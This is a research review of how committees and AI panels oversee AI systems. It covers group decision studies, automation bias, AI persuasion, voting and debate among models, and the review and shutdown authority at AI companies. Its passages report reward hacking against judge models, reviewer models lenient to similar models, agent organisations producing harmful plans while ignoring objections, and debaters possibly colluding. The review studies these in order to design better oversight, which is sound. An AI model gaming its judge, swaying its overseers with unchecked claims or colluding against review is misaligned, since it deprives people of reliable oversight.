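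Discussion mostly strengthened first impressions. Where members' partial information favoured candidate B, support for B rose from 61 per cent before discussion to 75 per cent after. Across the whole experiment, 52 of the 56 groups that reached a decision chose a candidate who had the most supporters, or tied for the most, before discussion.

Stasser and Titus explain this partly by chance. If each of four members has a 30 per cent chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all four know will come up 76 per cent of the time (1 − 0.7⁴), compared with 30 per cent for a fact that only one knows. With eight members, the first figure rises to 94 per cent and the second stays at 30. Members also tend to mention facts that support the option they already prefer.

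In 2012 Lu, Yuan and McLeod published a meta-analysis that combined the results of 65 hidden-profile experiments. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing*, a later hidden-profile experiment, reports their main result that groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision when the facts were divided among the members than when everyone had all of them. It also reports that larger groups talk for longer and spend more of the discussion on what everyone already knows, but do not necessarily decide better.

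Groups can fail this way even when their members' interests don't conflict. *Information Exchange in Group Decision Making* describes an experiment in which all the members were given the same preferences and paid for good choices, and most groups still chose the worse option. People also tend to judge a new fact by how well it fits what they already prefer, and another set of experiments suggests that almost half of groups would fail for this reason even if their members shared all their information.

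### Dissent, roles and private notes

Sincere disagreement helps a good deal. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006), groups of three students chose an airline pilot from four candidates. The best candidate had seven good points and three bad, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Each member saw only part of this information, which made the best candidate look slightly worse than the rest. The experimenters first asked the students for their private preferences, then used the answers to form groups that agreed or disagreed.

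| Preferences before the discussion | Groups that chose the best candidate |
|---|---|
| All preferred the same wrong candidate | 2 of 28 (7%) |
| Members disagreed, and nobody preferred the best candidate | 12 of 46 (26%) |
| Members disagreed, and one preferred the best candidate | 26 of 42 (62%) |
| Every member had all the information | 19 of 19 (100%) |

Disagreement helped even when everybody started out wrong, mainly because it kept people talking, and one dissenter helped as much as a three-way split. Groups that disagreed talked for 26 minutes on average and mentioned 71 per cent of the information. Groups that agreed stopped after 15 minutes, having mentioned 54 per cent, and one of them chose its pilot without mentioning any facts about the candidates.

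The 62 per cent figure warrants some caution. Few people preferred the best candidate on partial information, so the experimenters could not assign those who did to groups entirely at random. Those people may also have been better at the task. The comparison between 7 and 26 per cent does not have this problem.

A committee whose members all agree can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the favoured option, whatever she thinks of it. *Uncovering hidden profiles* found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than groups that talked freely, but they also had more personal conflict, which could make a decision harder to carry out. According to the paper, the benefit may shrink when the hidden profile is stronger, which is when the committee most needs it. In a direct comparison in 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues found that people who heard a sincere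 dissenter came up with more and better solutions than people who heard a devil's advocate. They measured individuals' ideas, though, not committees' decisions.

It also seems to help if members know each other's expertise. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively*, a blog's summary of a 2004 research review, lists this among the remedies, along with asking people to recall the relevant facts before the meeting. Recalling the facts isn't enough on its own. Stasser and Titus's students wrote down their preference and everything they could remember about the candidates just before meeting, and four-fifths of the groups with scattered facts still chose wrongly. Private notes would probably help more if somebody collected them.

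The best-supported remedy is to give every member all the facts, as the control condition in these experiments did. In that condition, 83 per cent of groups in one experiment and all of them in the other chose correctly. A secretary could approximate this by asking each reviewer to list what she knows for and against a release, then sending everyone the combined list before they discuss it. This would be harder than in the laboratory, where each candidate came with 10 or 16 short facts. An evaluation report on an AI model may run to hundreds of pages, and a reviewer may not recognise that something she knows is relevant.

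Members of standing committees often know each other, which may give them an advantage over the groups in most of these experiments. In *Group composition and decision making*, Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale gave groups a crime to solve. Groups of strangers were the most likely to name the right suspect when everyone had the same clues, but groups that included people who knew each other did better when members held different clues. The strangers tended to add up their opinions, while the acquaintances pooled what they knew.

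### People who check a machine's work

In most review of AI output, one person works alone, with no discussion. The main danger is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when one should have questioned it. In an experiment published in 2023, the radiologist Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms for signs of cancer. Each image came with a grade that supposedly came from an AI system, and the researchers had made 12 of these grades wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 per cent of the images correctly when the supplied grade was right and about 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82 and about 45 per cent.

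Training in the use of AI does not seem to be enough to protect doctors from a language model's errors. In 2025 Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of such training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for the others. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without deliberate errors, the errors lowered scores on the other three by about 23 percentage points.

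*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) concludes from earlier experiments that a system's explanations do not reliably teach people when to trust it. In one 2025 study it cites, Sunnie Kim and colleagues gave 308 people a language model's answers to factual questions. Adding an explanation made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave its sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. In another 2025 study, Jessica Bo and colleagues gave 400 people logic problems and estimation tasks, first alone and then with a model's advice. Warnings and similar measures made people follow bad advice less often, but generally did not make them better at telling good advice from bad.

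Citing sources helps only if somebody reads them. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "legitimacy laundering" for cases in which a system's conclusion gains authority from citations to real documents that do not support it. They want systems to display the exact passage behind each claim, and reviewers to justify important approvals in their own words. Both ideas are sensible, but the article is a perspective piece that does not test them.

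There is less evidence on time pressure. Emely Rosbach and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue images, first unaided and then with a program's advice. In about 7 per cent of cases, wrong advice led them to abandon a correct estimate. A time limit did not make this more common but seemed to make the consequences worse. With 28 participants, the study could easily have missed a moderate effect on frequency. It also covered a single task that takes seconds, so it provides little evidence about reviewers who have an afternoon to read a long report.

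These experiments probably understate the problem of rare errors, because their designers made errors common. In Qazi's study, half the cases had bad advice. If a reviewer checks 200 outputs a day and one in a hundred is wrong, she will find nothing wrong with 198 of them, and she could approve everything and still be right 99 per cent of the time. Kasneci and Kasneci hypothesise that this leads to "calibration debt", a growing gap between how much people rely on a system and how much its reliability justifies. In their account, repeated good experiences increase reliance, and serious failures may be too rare to reduce it again. They provide a schematic graph but no measurements. As models improve and errors become rarer, reviewers would get even less practice at finding them.

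An organisation can partly make up for the limits of reviewing single outputs by looking at many together. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which looks for patterns over days or weeks. Their example is a program that looks for bleeding in brain scans. A radiologist who reads one scan at a time may catch a particular mistake but can't easily tell that the program has been getting worse. Someone can detect that decline by comparing a month of the program's results with the patients' final diagnoses. Gaube and colleagues accept that nobody yet fully understands what makes oversight effective.

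### An AI system that argues its case

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems that tried to persuade people, unlike the programs in those experiments, which only gave advice. It reports four experiments with 6,923 participants and almost 19,000 conversations. In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with a person or an AI system that tried to persuade them. The conversation typically lasted 14 minutes, and participants were not told whether they were talking to a person or an AI system. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

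The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, spent about eight paid hours preparing and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinion, compared with the control group | Additional points for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
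| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Winners of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Forty-three of the debaters spent two four-hour coaching sessions using a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. Their improvement was small enough to be due to chance. None of the 275 people tested in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

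The AI's advantage apparently came from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, it did exactly as well as the coached debaters. Under those limits, it made about 12 factual claims per conversation, down from about 37. Across all groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds.

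Accuracy mattered much less, since false claims were about as persuasive as true ones. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader was giving them false information. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong correlated at only 0.05 with participants' sense that the persuader had made things up.

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after a conversation about the charity. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with the control group, and the AI raised it by about 21 pence.

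When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. This decline should not reassure a review body much, because it usually votes soon after it hears the evidence. By the time its members change their minds, a released model may be impossible to recall.

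### What this means for a panel that hears from the system under review

Among experimental participants who had opposed the proposal they discussed, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to a person. Suppose an AI system seeking approval answers questions about its own safety tests from a panel of five reviewers, all initially opposed. If each reviewer independently switches with probability 0.48, a majority will switch about 46 per cent of the time. If any one reviewer had a veto, all five would have to switch, which would happen only about 2.5 per cent of the time. With a probability of 0.3, around the middle of the human range, a majority would switch only 16 per cent of the time.

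These figures are only an illustration. Reviewers who hear the same presentation will not change their minds independently, so the veto would fail more often than that. On the other hand, Hackenburg and colleagues studied paid survey participants discussing public policy, often with no right answer and nothing at stake, whereas expert reviewers can look things up, ask for the original test records and take a week to decide. Knowledge protected participants somewhat, but the AI's advantage fell only from 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue to 5.4 among those who knew more.

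The hidden-profile experiments suggest a further risk, though nobody has measured it directly. Groups mostly discuss information that all their members have and tend to overlook information that only one member has. A review panel may therefore spend its time on what the system told everyone and overlook one member's doubt about a test she once ran herself.

A panel can reduce the risk by requiring written answers of fixed length and having someone outside the developer check each factual claim before the members read it. Members can also record their concerns before they see the system's answers. A length limit alone would not be enough, because the AI that wrote at human speed was still as persuasive as a coached champion debater. The checking matters more, because participants were bad at noticing false claims. The panel could also hear an opposing case, which participants in these experiments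 never heard.

### The experiment that is missing

None of these experiments tested a standing committee of experts that worked with a frontier model for several months and had the authority to stop it. It is hard to guess how such a committee would do. Its members would get to know each other, which helped in Gruenfeld and colleagues' experiment, but they would also get used to a system that was nearly always right. They would have more time and expertise than the volunteers, but more to lose by refusing.

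Running the experiment properly would require many committees. Suppose ordinary committees catch 30 per cent of planted hazards and a reform would raise this to 50 per cent. If each committee decides one case, researchers would need about 90 committees with the reform and 90 without it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. There are not 180 expert committees that review frontier models. Researchers could give a few committees many cases each, but one stubborn or unusually careful member would then affect every decision her committee made, and researchers might mistake her influence for an effect of the procedure.

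## Experiments on panels made of AI systems

Researchers can convene thousands of panels of AI models in an afternoon, but they will not find 180 expert committees to experiment on. Such AI panels could also review an AI agent's actions when people are too few or too slow. In the experiments on these panels, the experimenters chose the tasks and usually knew the right answers, so the results do not show how AI reviewers perform in ordinary use, for example when OpenAI has models monitor its own agents.

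### Three designs

Suppose an AI agent that maintains a company's computers asks for permission to delete an old customer database.

In a voting panel, a program sends the request and the relevant records to five models. Each votes "allow" or "refuse" without seeing the other votes. The program then counts the votes and applies a rule fixed in advance, such as a majority or a single veto.

In a debate, one model argues that the deletion is safe and another argues that it is not. Each writes a short statement, reads its opponent's and replies, usually for a set number of rounds. A judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, reads the exchange and decides. The debate is meant to help a judge who could not have found a flaw alone recognise it when a debater points it out.

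A panel can have a proposer and critics without assigning them sides. One model writes the plan for the deletion, others look for faults and may report that there are none, and a judge approves or refuses the plan. Drexler's open agency uses this design on a larger scale.

### How often models make the same mistake

The jury theorem assumes that voters err independently. Raw agreement is a poor test of independence, because two accurate models agree on most questions by being right. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, therefore measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

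One study compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. On a second set of 12,032 questions, most of them with ten options, the study compared 349 models. When two of these were both wrong, they agreed 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. So did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

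Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently, with a score they call CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. Two models that are each right 80 per cent of the time on four-option questions would agree on about 65 per cent of them by chance. If they actually agree on 80 per cent, κ is about 0.42. A score of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would. The full measure also accounts for the probability each model gives to every option.

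Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by ability and compared models from different developers within each band. The more capable the models were, the more their mistakes overlapped. Harder questions explained only a little of this, and the cause remains unclear.

More recent models show the same pattern. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) asked models to judge which of two answers was better. Errors correlated at 0.42 between frontier models from different companies, about the same as the 0.40 between different versions of Google's Gemini. Choosing a second reviewer from another company therefore added almost no independence. The correlation between a frontier model and an openly downloadable one was only 0.07, but the downloadable models were less accurate, and the panels with the most independent members did not always make the best decisions.

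Some of the overlap in errors may come from the tests. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) points out that similar training text would lead models to share errors, but so would a badly written question or a mistake in the answer key. When the key is wrong, models marked wrong for giving the same answer may be right.

### What a vote among such models is worth

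*Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula that converts a panel of n correlated voters into an equivalent number of independent ones:

effective votes = n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

Here γ is the correlation between any two voters. At γ = 0.1, a thousand voters are equivalent to about ten independent ones. At the 0.42 measured between frontier models, nine voters are equivalent to about two, and adding more can never raise that above 2.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a similar value, 2.2, on real panels of nine. The panels' majority votes were right 8 to 22 percentage points less often than they would have been if the judges' errors were independent, and judges beyond the fifth added almost nothing.

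*Odds Law* also works out when adding voters stops helping. If each voter is more likely to be right than wrong on every kind of case, correlation slows the improvement but doesn't stop it. But if some cases mislead most of the voters, a majority will usually get those cases wrong, however many vote. Suppose each model judges ordinary requests correctly nine times in ten, but 10 per cent of requests contain an unfamiliar hazard that each model recognises only three times in ten. One model is wrong about 16 per cent of the time, and a majority of five about 9 per cent. A majority of a thousand would be wrong 10 per cent of the time, because it would miss the hazard every time.

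The figures from Kim and colleagues matter most when there are more than two possible answers. Suppose two of five models choose the right answer out of four and the other three are wrong. If those three choose at random among the wrong options, they all pick the same one only one time in nine, and otherwise the right answer at least ties. If a shared misconception leads them to the same wrong option, it wins by three votes to two. When the only options are "allow" and "refuse", every model that errs gives the same wrong answer, so the panel's accuracy depends on how often its members err on the same requests.

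*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how much accuracy a panel can lose when its members make the same mistakes. Models that answered a question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 per cent. A company could benefit from that difference only if it knew in advance which model was best. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the others often outvoted it.

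*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026), which covers 67 frontier models, proves that no method of choosing among members' answers can succeed when every answer is wrong. Such cases were rare in the Colombian test, where most of the loss came from the majority rule. A lower threshold for objections would have made more use of the members who were right. Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, examined 174,384 votes by 28 models on four screening tasks. Choosing the threshold to reflect how serious each kind of mistake was reduced losses by about 13 per cent compared with majority voting, even though the calculation assumed that errors were independent. They also show that shared errors can change which threshold is best.

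### Debate before a judge

Early results on debate were encouraging. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) had models debate questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. The debaters argued for opposite answers over three rounds. They could quote the story, and software marked which quotations were genuine.

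| Judge | No help | One adviser, assigned either answer | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the AI judges more accurate, because persuasiveness helped the debater with the right answer more than its opponent, but a more persuasive single adviser made the judges less accurate. This is a good reason for a panel to hear an opposing case before accepting a persuasive AI system's answer.

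Much of the benefit came from the quotations, however. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) tested debate on nine sets of questions, including mathematics, logic and science. Debate beat a single adviser on all of them. But when the judge could see the same material as the debaters, debate had little or no advantage over letting the judge answer alone. A reviewer who has the full evaluation report is in the same position as that judge. In another test, the single adviser chose its own side, and judges believed it as readily when it was wrong as when it was right.

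Researchers have since studied which kinds of judge benefit from debate. In the debates for *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), judges with greater general capability did better, while the debaters' skill made little difference. Carro, Mester and colleagues compared human and AI judges in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026). Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known facts about science and technology, such as whether supersonic airliners ever had an established market. Each judge chose between two statements before reading the debate and again afterwards.

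| Judge | Right before | Right after | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41% | 58% | Yes |
| GPT-5.2 | 85% | 90% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 96% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92% | 91% | No |
| GPT-4o | 86% | 85% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85% | 79% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72% | 48% | Yes |

People who heard from a single adviser did not improve. Those who read a debate did only somewhat better than chance. They had started below chance because the experimenters balanced the group so that about half began with a false belief about the topic. The larger AI models had much less room to improve. Gemma, a small model, had plenty of room but got much worse, so debate can mislead a weak judge.

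### A proposer and a critic

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested the proposer-critic design on programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution and argued for it, and a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In one pairing, the proposer could solve 62.5 per cent of the puzzles by itself, and the judge only 12.5 per cent.

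The critic helped in three of the five model pairings. In those three, judges accepted wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often than with the proposer alone, and rejected correct ones about as often.

In the other two pairings the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at recognising a wrong solution, and the judge checked the solution much less often once there was a critic. The judge summarised the critic's disagreement as one more opinion when it should have tested it. Elasky and colleagues warn that five pairings are too few to establish a rule. Still, before relying on such a panel, a company could measure whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge checks the critic's claims. It could also save money by not having the two sides reply to each other, because that worked no better than a single independent criticism.

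The critics in that experiment never learned from the judge's decisions. A model trained on a judge's decisions, however, may have thousands of chances to discover what the judge misses, and can end up producing work that scores well but is wrong, which AI researchers call reward hacking. A committee that reviews the same team's proposals for years runs a similar risk.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Google model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Google model to judge its answers. Without a critic, the judge's scores kept rising while the answers got worse. Adding a critic kept the judge reliable for much longer. The trained model's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent with a critic, 72.6 per cent without one, and 77.3 per cent when an answer key replaced the judge.

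In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer criticisms, and the judge sided with it on almost every problem. A 150-word limit solved this but left the critic less room to explain a complicated fault. Each test problem had a single correct answer to check against, unlike a decision to release a model.

### Letting the models discuss

The models on an AI panel can also deliberate. Each model answers, reads the others' answers and may change its own. Many computer scientists confusingly call this debate too. *Debate or Vote* (2025) compared deliberation with a simple majority vote on seven sets of questions, and in most cases the vote did just as well. *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that further rounds of discussion before the vote slightly reduced accuracy.

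Discussion can also make a panel look more certain than it should. In *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), three models voted, discussed the question and voted again. Discussion raised accuracy by about one percentage point in two of three model families, but it consistently increased the share of questions on which all three voters agreed on a wrong answer. A manager who sees only the final votes would take that agreement as strong evidence that the answer is right.

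Carro and colleagues studied panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4. A model that disagreed with the other two changed its answer 25 per cent of the time, compared with 8 per cent for models in the majority. When the panel had to reach a consensus, lone dissenters changed their answers 54 per cent of the time, and the panels became less accurate. Dissenters with the right answer changed it somewhat more often than those with the wrong one, even though they had reported more confidence.

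Discussion raised the accuracy of a panel of seven AI models from 58 to 64 per cent when the models came from several companies and had different invented backgrounds, but slightly lowered the accuracy of seven identical models. Enlarging the panels from three to seven members made no significant difference. Schulz-Hardt and colleagues had likewise found that groups of students gained from disagreement among their members.

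Carro and colleagues got their best result with human judges by weighting each vote by the judge's confidence. After a debate, the weighted votes were right 65 per cent of the time, and letting the judges discuss the debate did not improve the result. A panel of humans or AI systems should therefore record each member's vote before any discussion, and keep that record whatever the panel later agrees.

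### Leniency towards similar models

An AI reviewer can have an unintended bias towards some models. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' free-text answers as right or wrong, without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for differences in accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as right and 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51 per cent to 41).

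Kim and colleagues describe how a judge model that makes the same mistake as another model marks the wrong answer as right, and so overrates models weaker than itself. It also underrates stronger models, because it marks their correct answers wrong on questions it would get wrong itself.

Models are even more lenient with their own work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models missed more risky actions and faulty code when reviewing them in the conversation where they had produced them than when reviewing the same material in a new conversation. Telling a model that it was the author did not by itself have this effect. A developer can avoid the problem by starting each review in a new conversation. Developers who test their reviewer models only on prepared examples will overestimate how well those models check their own work.

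These models had nothing to gain by protecting one another, so the results are not evidence for or against Yudkowsky's argument that capable systems would collude. Debate experiments usually assume that the debaters won't collude. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* acknowledges that its version of debate requires two debaters who really oppose each other, and that advanced agents might work together to deceive the judge.

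### Organisations of agents

Companies increasingly use groups of AI agents that divide up a project and check each other's work. In *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a group follows its developer's rules as well as a single agent does. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its Claude models.

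The researchers built 12 tasks in which the most profitable solution was harmful. In ten of them, a simulated consulting firm had to write a business plan. These were based on cases brought by American regulators. In one, the client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which the lender in the real case had pursued through discriminatory loans. In the other two tasks, a software team had to write a program. One program had to recommend news articles, and false stories attracted more readers. The other had to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis on a limited budget.

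With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations produced better business results than single agents but did worse on ethics. The ethics score for consulting plans measured how well they followed the published principles that Anthropic trains Claude to follow. For software, it measured how many false stories the program recommended or how many cases of sepsis it missed. Single agents refused more of the consulting tasks, but that explained only about a fifth of the ethics gap on those tasks. People who rated 74 of the plans without knowing which kind of system had written them also found the organisations' plans less ethical.

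The transcripts suggest two reasons. Managers split the work into narrow tasks, and an agent asked only to project revenue did not consider who might be hurt. Agents with broader roles did raise objections by email, but the others ignored them and then stopped writing to them. In the software team, reviewers tended to run the existing tests and then rubber-stamp the work. One reviewer had itself written a balanced method for ranking news, yet it approved a colleague's plan that promoted as much misinformation as possible. Shen and colleagues suspect that each agent left ethics to someone else, as Sagan's guards relied on each other to stay vigilant.

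A newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, removed most of the gap on some tasks and none of it on another.

| Task | Organisation's ethics score relative to a single agent's, Opus 4.1 | The same, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consulting plans | −0.48 | −0.05 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 |
| News recommendations | −0.14 | −0.14 |

The scores run from 0 to 1. Claude Sonnet 4 showed as large a gap as Opus 4.1, but OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini mostly showed none. GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics whether it worked alone or in a group, and GPT-5-mini had trouble even sending emails in the right format. The result therefore shows a risk with some models on tasks designed to tempt them, but it does not measure how often real organisations of agents misbehave. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) adds that such studies do not establish that each agent was fully aligned before it joined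 the group.

Shen and colleagues tried 90 arrangements of 3 to 16 agents, some hierarchical and some flat, and the gap did not depend strongly on the structure. Simple review steps did not close it. The researchers leave a monitor that watches the whole organisation, and rules that bind all of its agents, to future work. Such a monitor would need to see the entire task and be able to stop it, since the agents that objected in these experiments could only send emails.

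## Review bodies inside AI companies: the record so far

Unlike the AI agents that raised objections in those experiments, some people at frontier developers can, at least formally, stop a project. Since 2023 the leading companies have published rules on who reviews a dangerous model and who decides what happens to it. In 2026 OpenAI halted several pieces of its work. The rules are usually clear about who gives advice but vaguer about who can stop a training run, and companies rarely disclose who ordered a particular halt.

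### How a decision moves through OpenAI

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023, sets out what happens when the company's testers find that a new model could, for example, help an amateur make a dangerous virus. The testers report on the danger and the available safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of staff from across the company, reviews the report and recommends what to do. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides. Glamsham's *OpenAI to fend off AI user harm* quotes the rule that the board of directors "holds the right to reverse decisions".

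The Safety Advisory Group has no authority to order a stop. OpenAI (2025) says the group's job is to make recommendations to leadership. According to *OpenAI Revamps Safety Protocol*, the chief executive appoints members to one-year terms, so a member who keeps advising against his plans needs him to reappoint her. OpenAI also asked the group to maintain a fast track for emergencies. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) says only that decisions may be reviewed with the group, leaving open whether any must be.

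OpenAI's board oversees safety through its Safety and Security Committee. When OpenAI set up the committee, its members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and it could only make recommendations to the full board (OpenAI, 2024). A few months later, in *An update on our safety & security practices*, OpenAI made it an independent oversight committee chaired by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Altman left, and the committee gained the power to delay a release until OpenAI had addressed safety concerns.

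In October 2025 OpenAI became a more conventional business, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware used the occasion to set terms. A nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, now owns about a quarter of the company, OpenAI Group. Business Standard's *OpenAI drops 'safely' from mission as new structure tests AI's loyalties* lists the main safety conditions:

- The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation's board and can require measures that may include halting a release.
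- On safety and security, the directors of OpenAI Group must consider only the company's mission and not its finances.
- The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors.

The committee can use this power even if the model is within OpenAI's own risk limits. This matters because the people who write the limits might not have foreseen the problem.

In the Business Standard article, a scholar of nonprofit governance objects that all but one of the directors sat on both boards and would have to oversee themselves. The exception was Kolter, the committee's chair, who attends meetings of OpenAI Group's board without a vote. He is therefore more independent than most of his colleagues on the committee, but they can outvote him because a committee decides by majority.

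Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, joined the committee in September 2026. He too has only an observer's seat at OpenAI Group, according to *Paul Christiano entra nel consiglio OpenAI* (2026). In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), Christiano wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. If the hidden-profile experiments are a guide, one sincere dissenter may improve the committee's discussions. He also wrote that outsiders should judge OpenAI by behaviour and results they can verify, and his presence on the committee is not such a result.

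Two gaps remain in the committee's authority. Under the published framework, a leadership decision stands unless the board reverses it, so a release goes ahead if the committee is deadlocked or badly informed. The 2025 terms also focus on releases and do not clearly give the committee power over training runs or models that OpenAI uses only internally.

### Anthropic's trust and its scaling policy

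Anthropic's best-known safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, holds a special class of shares that lets it elect some of the company's directors. The number it can elect grows over time to a majority of the board. The trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. If they thought the company was being reckless, they could elect more cautious directors, who could overrule or replace the chief executive.

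The trustees have real authority over Anthropic's board, and because it comes from shares, it is easier to enforce in court than a promise. But changing the board takes weeks or months, and the trustees cannot halt a release themselves. Anthropic has disclosed that a large enough majority of its shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent.

The responsible scaling officer, an employee who makes sure Anthropic follows its Responsible Scaling Policy, handles faster decisions. Under the 2024 version of the policy, this officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough, and informed the board and the trust. Jared Kaplan, who took the post that year, is a co-founder with shares in the company. He understands the models very well, but a long delay could cost him a lot of money.

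In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic originally pledged to stop training more capable models if its existing ones became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, until the safeguards caught up. Version 3.0, in force since February 2026, dropped this pledge. Anthropic no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over its competitors. It now publishes goals for its safety work and regular reports on the risks of its models.

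Anthropic justified the change by arguing that a careful developer that stops alone may let less careful ones take the lead. Soares raised the same problem about dividing up AI systems. The drawback is that the promise now depends on Anthropic's own judgement about its competitors, and in a close race the condition may never apply. OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

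Anthropic's old pledge to pause was weaker than it looked because the company wrote it, decided when it applied and could repeal it. To bind a company's future managers, a pause rule has to be in a document they cannot rewrite.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI

The other large American developers describe their arrangements more briefly.

| Company | Who reviews | What the reviewers can do |
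|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Responsibility and Safety Council; AGI Safety Council for extreme risks | Recommend whether a project should continue and on what conditions; approve plans for models that reach a danger threshold |
| Meta | Senior managers | Stop work on a model whose risk they class as critical and cannot reduce |
| Microsoft | AETHER, an advisory committee; senior executives | AETHER advises; the executives decide on deployment |
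| xAI | A "risk owner" for each main hazard | Work to reduce that hazard; the company may shut a system down in an emergency |

All of these reviewers work for the company whose models they review. Meta has a well-funded independent body, the Oversight Board, and has agreed to follow its rulings. But the board rules on Facebook and Instagram posts and has no say over the release of AI models.

In September 2026, Microsoft's AI division published a draft code of conduct requiring that its models never resist correction or shutdown. Rosenbacke and colleagues approve of the rule but point out that it does not settle who controls the shutdown switch or who decides to use it.

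Researchers at the University of Oxford and the nonprofit SaferAI searched the public documents of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for who has the power to pause, restrict or reroute a model. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), no published document named a person or team with that power. One named role could approve a model's temporary use before an audit was finished, but the researchers found no role responsible for withdrawing it. A company may have assigned these jobs privately. Even so, outsiders cannot check whether the person is independent enough to do the job, and an employee who notices a problem at night may not know whom to call.

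### Google's advisory council

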